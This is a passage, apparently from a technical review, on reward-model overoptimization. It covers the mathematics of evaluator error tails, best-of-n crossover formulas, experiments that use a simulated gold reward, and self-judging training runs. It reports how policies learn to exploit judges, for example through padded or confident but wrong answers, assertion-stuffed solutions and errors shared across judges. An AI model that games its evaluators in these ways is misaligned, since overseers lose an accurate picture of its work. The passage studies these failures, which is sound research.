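Both models looked light-tailed, which is encouraging, but there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, so the search could have missed much worse ones. A light-tailed score also suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

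The heavy-tailed failure does occur when researchers build a heavy tail into the reward. Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on a reward model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, with an adaptive KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. By the end its text was full of them and scored above a billion. Clipping the scores would have prevented this failure.

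### Errors that depend on quality

Theorems 4, 5 and 6 all assume that error and quality are independent, which is probably not true of real evaluators. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as they optimized against reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so whatever gives an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. An example would be a long, confident answer padded with invented detail.

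Light tails give little protection once independence fails. Kwa and colleagues offer a case in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the middling ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Among answers scoring above 5, those middling answers outnumber the truly excellent ones by more than 10,000 to one. Raising the bar further therefore cannot push average quality past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but normal errors still favour the better of the middling answers, so the correct limit is 1.)

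Gui and colleagues prove that when an evaluator's errors are normally distributed but their spread varies with answer quality, the top-scoring answers come from the quality level with the widest spread as selection gets stronger. If the spread is widest for the worst answers, strong enough selection returns those answers, a worse result than choosing at random.

Their simulations reached that point within 512 samples. In one of the failing settings, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. An evaluator would fit this description if it reliably identified competent work but often misjudged nonsense, or if it had not been trained on the strange answers a new policy produces.

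### Competition between right and wrong answers

A simpler way to allow for dependence is to give right and wrong answers separate score distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) does this for tasks that have an answer key. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

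Suppose both distributions are normal. Right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, the right ones usually win at small n. As n grows, the wider spread counts for more and more, until the two maximums meet:

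$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

Write Δ for the mean gap, μ_c − μ_w, and δ for the spread difference, σ_w − σ_c. Solving for n then gives the crossover:

$$n^*=e^{\Delta^2/(2\delta^2)}$$

| Mean gap | Spread difference | Crossover n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 270,000 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.5 billion |
| 1 | 0.15 | 4.5 billion |

An evaluator that widens the mean gap from 1 to 1.5 postpones the crossover about a thousandfold but does not eliminate it. The crossover disappears only if the scores of wrong answers become no more spread out than those of right ones, which higher average accuracy does not guarantee.

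Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for when wrong answers catch up, not as the number of samples that gives the best result. The two can differ greatly. For a policy that is right half the time, with a spread of 1 for right answers, a spread of 1.3 for wrong ones, and a mean gap of 1, direct calculation puts peak accuracy at about 71%, near n = 15. Accuracy is still about 64% at the nominal crossover of n = 260 and falls to about 43% at n = 10,000.

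With a mean gap of 1.5, accuracy peaks at about 86% near n = 80 and is still about 67% at n = 270,000. The better evaluator gives a higher peak and a much slower decline, but the decline starts at an n only about five times larger.

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, in mathematics and programming. In about 71% of the cases they counted, right answers had a higher mean score and a narrower spread than wrong answers, which is the condition under which the theory predicts an eventual decline in accuracy. Yet overall accuracy kept rising, for example from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192 with one 8-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy fell only on the problems where the researchers identified reward hacking, from 15.7% to 4.9%.

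The normal approximation may explain part of this mismatch. Many of the measured distributions have a long tail of low scores, which widens the spread of wrong answers' scores without helping any wrong answer win. The formula can therefore predict a decline that the upper tail does not support.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways in which true quality can respond to stronger selection, including steady improvement and eventual decline. When answers are either right or wrong, Yano and colleagues link each response to two conditions. Going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time (an AUC above 0.5). At very large n, the result depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the highest scores.

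| Curve as n grows | Name | AUC | Answers that dominate the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Monotonic improvement | Above 0.5 | Right |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Wrong |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking | Below 0.5 | Right |
| Falls throughout | Immediate decline | Below 0.5 | Wrong |

A developer who tests an evaluator on a few samples per prompt therefore learns about its AUC, but cannot tell whether performance will keep improving or eventually decline as the number of samples grows.

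Gui and colleagues prove that the curve has no more turning points than Q. So if quality rises and then falls just once along the score ranking, the curve turns at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve turns at most once whenever true quality is bounded, which is too general. Suppose the right answers are those scoring between the median and the top 1%, plus the top one in 10,000, and the rest are wrong. Best-of-n accuracy then rises to about 93% at n = 6, drops below 6% near n = 460, and climbs back towards 100%.

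Wahi works out exactly an example with five possible answers, which shows how much the effect of stronger selection depends on which answers the evaluator misjudges. The policy's average quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One evaluator gives its top score to an answer with a quality of only 0.1, which the policy produces once in 200 tries. With this evaluator, best-of-n raises average quality to 0.68 at n = 8, but quality falls back to 0.29 at n = 100 and approaches 0.1 as n grows further.

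If another evaluator overrates a worthless answer that the policy already gives half the time, quality falls from the first extra sample. Selection is therefore useful over some range of n when the evaluator's errors are rare, but it may not help at any n if they are common.

### Why KL divergence does not rank the danger

A policy's distance from the original one does not measure its exposure to the evaluator's errors. In a small example from Wahi, the original policy chooses among three worthless answers with equal probability, and the evaluator wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. The original policy's average score is therefore 1/3 too high, even though its distance from itself is zero.

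One new policy moves most of its probability to a different answer, which the evaluator correctly scores at zero. Its KL divergence is 0.280 nats, and its overestimate falls to 0.15. Another policy raises the overrated answer's probability from 1/3 to 0.4. Its divergence is only 0.013 nats, but its overestimate grows to 0.4.

A limit on KL divergence caps how much worse the overestimate can get. If the evaluator's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi shows that the average overestimate changes by at most M·√(KL/2). For the policy at 0.013 nats, the bound allows a change of up to 0.08, and the actual change is 0.07. But at 2 nats, slightly more than best-of-16 can reach, the bound equals M, which the change could never exceed anyway.

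### What has to be measured

How much a more capable evaluator helps depends on the distribution of its errors, which the theory has to take as given. If a new evaluator halves every error and the original errors were normal with standard deviation 1, an overestimate of more than 4 points becomes about 50 billion times rarer. If the probability of an overestimate larger than x instead falls as 1/x³, it becomes only eight times rarer, and drawing eight times as many samples restores the original risk. Shrinking all errors by the same factor does not make a heavy tail light. Whether more capable models only shrink their errors or also make the tail lighter is an empirical question.

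Testing with finite samples cannot completely settle whether stronger selection will eventually lower quality. Best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of answers, so a pool of 1,000 answers contains almost no evidence about selection from a million. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the evaluator's errors had a tail heavy enough to guarantee that quality would eventually return to average, but quality rose steadily up to the largest budget tested, 512 samples.

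The same caution applies to their results on real reward models. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation, but the public dataset they used has just 32 answers per prompt.

Measuring Q(u), the separate distributions for right and wrong answers, or the dependence between error and quality also requires answers that someone has graded accurately. Yano and colleagues restrict their theory to problems with an answer key for this reason. When quality means what people would approve of on reflection, researchers can still measure the tail of an evaluator's scores, but they cannot directly measure the tail of its errors.

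## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Measuring an evaluator's errors among its highest-scoring answers takes far more correct scores than people can supply. Some researchers therefore treat a large model's scores as correct. They train a smaller model to imitate the large one, optimize against the smaller model, and track how the larger model's score changes. Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, and many later experiments copy it.

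### A reward model in place of people

The large model, called the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In the main experiments, the policy is a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that was first trained on human-written answers.

The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 of these comparisons, set 10% aside for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they then optimized against each proxy, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

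### Two formulas for the curve

The fitted formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

R is the average gold score, measured from the original policy's average. The coefficient α describes how fast optimization pays off at first, and β how fast the benefit erodes. (This β is unrelated to the price of a KL penalty, which usually has the same letter.)

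In the normal model from the previous section, the gold score and d both grow roughly as √(ln n), so the curve would be nearly a straight line, αd. The βd² term in the first formula is the departure from that line, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

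The best-of-n formula was chosen using results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, well. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very short training.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the score is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βe^(α/β − 1).

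The coefficients in this table are made up, to show how the formulas behave:

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

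Halving β in the best-of-n formula doubles the best attainable score and moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to about 200 billion. The peak in reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to β, moving from 20 nats to 106 when β is cut by a quarter. But both formulas have a peak as long as β is above zero. If the formulas hold, a better evaluator delays overoptimization, possibly beyond any optimization pressure a developer would apply, but doesn't eliminate it.

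### Larger evaluators and more data

Larger proxies had a lower β. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy appeared as a lower β.

The proxies ranged from 1/400 of the policy's size to 2.5 times its size, and the trend was smooth throughout, with no break where the two were equally large. This suggests that increasing the evaluator's capability helps gradually, with no threshold where it matches the policy's, at least when capability is measured by size.

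More training data also helped, though the trend in the coefficients was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula for the effect of data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their policy 4 billion, and their proxies 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples.

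That highest score grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two, but √M and M fitted much worse. Under either logarithmic formula, returns diminish quickly. Doubling √(ln M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

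The reasoning behind the formula is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal draws lies at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. No method of using the comparisons can exceed that limit, and pushing the KL divergence much beyond ln M gains nothing. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when the proxy was as large as the policy. However, their proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A capable evaluator generalizes and has knowledge from earlier training, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

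Size and accuracy don't fully predict how well an evaluator resists optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and found a counterexample. Its five proxies differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Optimizing against the proxy with the highest held-out error did not cause overoptimization, while optimizing against others with lower error did.

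Coste and colleagues also tested reward models of 1.3 billion parameters with a policy of 1.4 billion. They selected from 12,500 answers using either one reward model or the average score of five. The gold model scored the average's selection higher 72% of the time. The single reward model, though about as large as the policy, had therefore selected many answers because of errors that nearly identical models did not share.

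*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. But a perfectly accurate reward model that gave the policy's answers nearly equal scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did.

### Does a larger policy find more errors?

Gao and colleagues tested whether enlarging the policy does about as much harm as shrinking the evaluator, as it should if the capability gap is what matters. They optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both policies. A 3-billion-parameter proxy, larger than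 one policy and smaller than the other, gave similar results.

The result surprised them because they had expected a larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster and to learn more from each training step. Instead, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps. One explanation they suggest is that training mainly reweights the answers a policy already gives, as the formula for the penalized optimum does. A larger policy would then start with a better mix of answers without putting any more pressure on the evaluator.

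Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, and call their exploration of policy size limited. This is thin evidence for a general rule. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) nevertheless cites the finding as part of its justification for experimenting on a policy of only 410 million parameters.

Newer results are mixed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, checked the answers against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that a panel of three much stronger models unanimously rejected. This share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies. The panel rated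 the larger policies' answers as better, but as in the 2022 experiment, larger and smaller policies exploited the judge at about the same rate.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using a 4-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, the gold ratings of larger policies tended to peak earlier. They peaked at about step 460, near the end of training, for the two smallest policies, at about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and at about step 130 for the largest. This pattern did not appear when the judge gave only a verdict. Larger policies instead reached higher gold ratings.

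This does not directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence rather than training step. A larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues have KL figures for these runs, but the data are too smoothed and incomplete to settle the point. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

The run in which the reasoning judge and the policy both had 4 billion parameters directly tests the case where the two are the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten comparisons in eleven. Under the gold model's judgments, the policy at step 320 would win about 85% of comparisons with the policy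 at step 460.

The peak does not always stay at one KL divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes runs that replaced the usual penalty on distance with a reward for varied answers. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, while policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not collapse at similar KL divergences. The middle size fared worst, so these results don't show a trend with capability. A developer therefore cannot assume that a KL limit that is safe for one model is safe for another.

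### Reinforcement learning, KL divergence and the penalty

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same effect, good or bad. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while in best-of-n it grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning is unrelated to reward, as when the policy changes its wording in ways that don't affect either reward model's score.

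The two methods look more alike when the proxy score is the measure of pressure. On this measure, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but peaks at a higher gold score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) broadly supports the comparison, since labellers rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally good when both had the same average reward, although PPO had moved further from the original policy.

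When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They therefore left the penalty out of their other runs, though they warned that the penalty's effect might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

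Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization of a single reward model with a large enough penalty, but this significantly lowered the gold score, as one would expect from stopping well before the peak. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with a verdict-only judge, weakening the equivalent restraint raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Those policies had probably not yet reached their peak, in which case any restraint only limited their improvement.

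Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. Suppose developers divide the total distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each one. Each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and adding up the k stages gives

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

The gain from retraining is βd ln k. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4, four stages would raise the gold score at the old peak from 1.8 to about 4.3. This gives a rough estimate of the benefit if, as Byrnes replies, people can keep correcting an evaluator as the policy finds its errors. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every stage and that the distances can be summed. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption in repeated training.

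### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO inverts the formula for the penalized optimum. If the policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be proportional to ln(π/π₀), the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made an answer. The policy therefore also serves as an implicit evaluator of the same size.

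Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. Instead of a gold reward model, they used GPT-4 to judge how often the policy's summaries beat those in the dataset.

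With these methods, quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the results do not favor either formula.

The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized less, and hardly at all with IPO. Enlarging a DPO policy also enlarges its implicit evaluator, so this result is consistent with the finding that larger evaluators are more robust and doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that policy size makes no difference.

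The cause also differs from ordinary exploitation, since there is no separate model to give a mistaken score. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate it with three possible answers. Suppose A beats B in one comparison, B beats A in another, and nobody has rated C. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely satisfies DPO's training objective, even one that almost always answers C.

### What a stand-in for human judgment can show

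A gold model can score each of 60,000 answers to a prompt by the same standard, so researchers can measure the whole curve and change one factor at a time. The results show how an evaluator's departures from a known standard grow as selection pressure increases. They leave out the gap between that standard and human judgment, a second source of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation.

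An example from the paper shows the problem. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which counts as an improvement in the experiment because the gold model scored it higher, at 0.55.

Gold models also agree only moderately with people. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of human preferences on test data. Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people, who typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Gao and colleagues' gold labels had no such noise, which may affect the curve. Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing gold reward decline under best-of-n,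 even at 12,500 samples, until they reversed a quarter of the labels.

A more serious problem is that the proxy and the gold model can make the same mistakes. Any error they share counts as true quality, so the experiment understates overoptimization. Raychev and colleagues' gold model and judges all come from the Qwen3 family. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. Someone reading several of these stories would surely object to the repetition, but a judge that compares one pair at a time has little chance of detecting it.

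Checking a simulated true reward against human judgments helps only if the check covers the answers that selection favours. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with 79% of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, but the stories in that test were written by people. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as human graders agreed with each other, but the answers came from older GPT-4 models. Neither check covers the unusual answers that a policy writes after long optimization.

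Outside evidence still suggests that the decline is real. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, a benchmark with its own grading criteria from physicians. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Human ratings in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also suggest that ROUGE, a crude measure of word overlap, deteriorates much faster under best-of-n than a trained reward model does.

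The design also limits how capable the proxy can be, because the gold model has to be better than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses proxies and policies of the same size, and its larger pairs needed a different, stronger gold model for this reason. Researchers can study evenly matched pairs only when a more capable model is available to grade them. No such model exists for the most capable evaluators, and nobody has shown that any model is good enough to serve as the gold model for judgments of what people would approve of on reflection.

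Gao and colleagues gave another reason their formulas might fail. Their policies were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, for instance by working out what it overlooks and writing answers that exploit this. Gao and colleagues thought more capable systems might one day do so, possibly changing the curve abruptly, and advised caution in extrapolating. The later experiments cover a wider range of models but don't test this possibility, because their policies have at most 32 billion parameters and write single answers to ordinary prompts.

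## Experiments in which a model is selected by its own judgments

When a task has an answer key, researchers can have a model judge its own answers, use those judgments to select answers or train the model, and check the results against the key. The key provides the correct scores, so they do not need a more capable model for that. The policy and the evaluator are the same model, which is the strictest form of equal capability.

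### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou ran this test with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In each round of training, the model answers each of 128 problems four times, then grades every answer between 0 and 1 without access to the answer key. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.5. Zhou pairs passing answers with failing answers to the same problem and uses DPO to train the model to favour the passing answers. A typical run has two rounds, so the model grades only about 1,000 answers during training.

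A separate program checks final answers against the answer key. Its verdicts are never used in prompts or training, so the policy cannot adapt to them. By this check, accuracy on 1,319 test problems was 20.9% before self-play and 20.2% after, while the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%. By the end, the judge passed about 96% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

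The judge was poor even before training, when its pass rate exceeded accuracy by 51 percentage points. Selection widened the gap to 74 points.

To test whether the judge caused the increase, Zhou repeated the training with rewards based on the answer key instead of the judge. The gap then changed by less than one point. But accuracy rose by only three points, even though every reward was correct. Zhou had deliberately kept the policy weak by switching off its reasoning mode and requiring a short structured reply. The policy therefore had little room to earn reward by solving more problems, so under the judge it could raise its score almost only by making its errors more convincing.

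Making the policy and judge larger together helped little. After self-play, the gap was 64 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 62 at 8 billion and 53 at 14 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model was the strictest judge at first, passing 44% of its own wrong answers. After self-play, the original version of that judge passed 93% of the new policy's wrong answers, the highest rate of the three sizes for which Zhou reports it.

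Chance also matters. Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly. Perhaps the policy has to produce a persuasive kind of error by chance before training can reinforce it, and in those two runs it did not.

The errors shared no surface feature that a developer could monitor. In the inflated Gemma runs, answers became much longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Qwen's accepted errors became shorter on average and had a clean layout but faulty arithmetic.

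### Other judges pass the same errors

Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to larger Qwen models and to models from other developers, none of which was used in the training. If self-play only exploited the quirks of one judge, these other judges would detect the errors.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before self-play | Wrong answers passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
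| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, the Qwen models most and Llama least, so some of what the policy learned was specific to its own model family.

Requiring three judges to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone. If their errors were independent, the three would have unanimously passed 47% of the wrong answers after self-play, and they passed 55%. (The unanimous figures come from one run. The average over three runs rose to 65%.)

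Zhou explains this with a simple model in which all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of wrong answers look plausible, and each judge passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then passes half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, three judges would unanimously pass 12.5% of wrong answers, but three judges in this model pass 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, they pass 73%.

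Zhou proves that no way of combining the verdicts avoids this problem, as long as an extra pass from one judge never turns the group's verdict into a fail. The proof assumes that the judges respond only to plausibility. A judge that ran a program or redid a calculation would have other evidence.

Using the unanimous verdict as the training reward did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges passed from 41% to 73%. The share passed by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the group rose from 56% to 85%.

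### Sixteen samples without training

Best-of-n selection produced a similar gap without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and then judge them without running them. The system returned a random program from those the model had approved, and hidden tests showed whether it worked.

When the number of samples increased from one to sixteen, the share of problems for which the judge passed the returned program rose from about 47% to 88%, but the real success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the two rates grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

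Choosing among sixteen samples applies very little selection pressure, especially when the judge only passes or fails each program. If the judge passes 47% of the programs for a problem, the KL divergence cannot exceed about 0.76 nats (1.1 bits), far below the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI reports for reinforcement learning.

The gap can grow this quickly because, as with rare errors, the judge only has to pass one wrong program. If the policy cannot solve a problem and the judge has an independent 10% chance of passing each wrong program, it will pass at least one of sixteen 81% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B passed about 45% of its own wrong programs.

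Selection slightly increased real success here, but it made the judge's verdict on the chosen program a very poor estimate of that success. The judge's errors may not fully explain why the gain was small. If the policy solves some problems almost every time and others never, even a perfect judge has few chances to help.

Zhou also had other models judge the same programs. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap at sixteen samples was 38 points. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap depended almost entirely on the prompt. The judge understated success by 11 points with a strict prompt and overstated it by 72 points with a lenient one.

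### How accuracy limits the gap

The gap between pass rate and accuracy has a ceiling. Let a be the policy's accuracy, T the judge's true positive rate and F its false positive rate. The pass rate is aT + (1 − a)F, and subtracting a gives

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)F-a(1-T)\le 1-a$$

The gap widens only when a wrong answer is passed, and it shrinks when a right answer is failed. It therefore cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In the main self-play experiment, that limit was 79 points and the gap reached 74.

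The largest possible gap is therefore much smaller when the policy is accurate. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it got 84% of a related set of maths problems right, so the gap could be at most 16 points. After self-play, it was 9. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy was 89% and the gap was −4 points, meaning the judge was slightly too strict.

This ceiling applies only to the average across answers. In the run with long reasoning, the judge still passed 54% of the wrong answers after self-play. The ceiling also rises if training lowers the policy's accuracy, which happens in some longer runs.

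### Self-rewarding training and its gains

In self-rewarding training, a model's judgments of its own answers supply the reward. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B this way for three rounds in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an early and influential example. The resulting model beat many established systems, including Claude 2, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. A language model also judges that leaderboard's entries, so some of the gain could reflect errors that the two judges share.

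Checking accuracy against answer keys gives better evidence, and it shows that the gains can be real. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, the same problems Zhou used. The model judged its own solutions by answering "Is the answer correct?", and its reward was the log-probability of Yes. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a run trained with the answer key.

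The result probably differs from Zhou's mainly because this policy had room to improve. It could write out its working, and it had not yet received the extra training that teaches a model to answer questions well. Better solutions were available, and the judge favoured them often enough for accuracy to rise.

With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with repetitions of the final answer and assertions such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". At peak accuracy, the gap between reward and accuracy could be at most about 10 points, but that limit rose as accuracy fell.

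Showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse, with a slight loss of accuracy. Averaging the policy's verdict with those of three other models did not prevent it.

The wording of the judge's prompt can also affect whether a model learns to exploit the judge. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the model judged the answers. The model learned to exploit the judge under three of the four prompts. It did not under the fourth and most explicit prompt, which gave about the same 20% gain as using a program to check the arithmetic. Countdown suits this method because checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

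In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on medical questions that have no single right answer, using the model's own grades as the reward. The model graded its replies against about eleven criteria that physicians had written for each question. They used no KL penalty and made ten passes through 4,000 questions, with four replies per question in each pass, for a total of 160,000 self-graded replies. The model's score on a separate set of hard questions, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.500, but its replies became less concise and less clear.

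This is the best evidence that a model can learn a lot from its own judgments on open-ended work. But the physicians had already decided what a good reply should contain, so the model only had to judge whether its reply met each requirement. Even then, it graded generously before training, giving its own replies to the hard questions an average of 0.288, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them.

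Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026, *Soft-SVeRL*) trained Command R7B to follow instructions, using the same changing weights to write answers and to judge them against a checklist. Despite the checklist, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check compliance, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. When policy and judge share weights, the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the judge becomes more lenient. Dash and colleagues think the judge drifted towards answering Yes to everything.

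They stabilized training by giving the judge labelled examples and penalizing lenient verdicts, and the score rose to 77.0%. Those runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show that the fix works in longer training. Sharing weights does not always make the judge worse, since Ye and colleagues' model also judged with its updated weights and its agreement with physicians did not decline.

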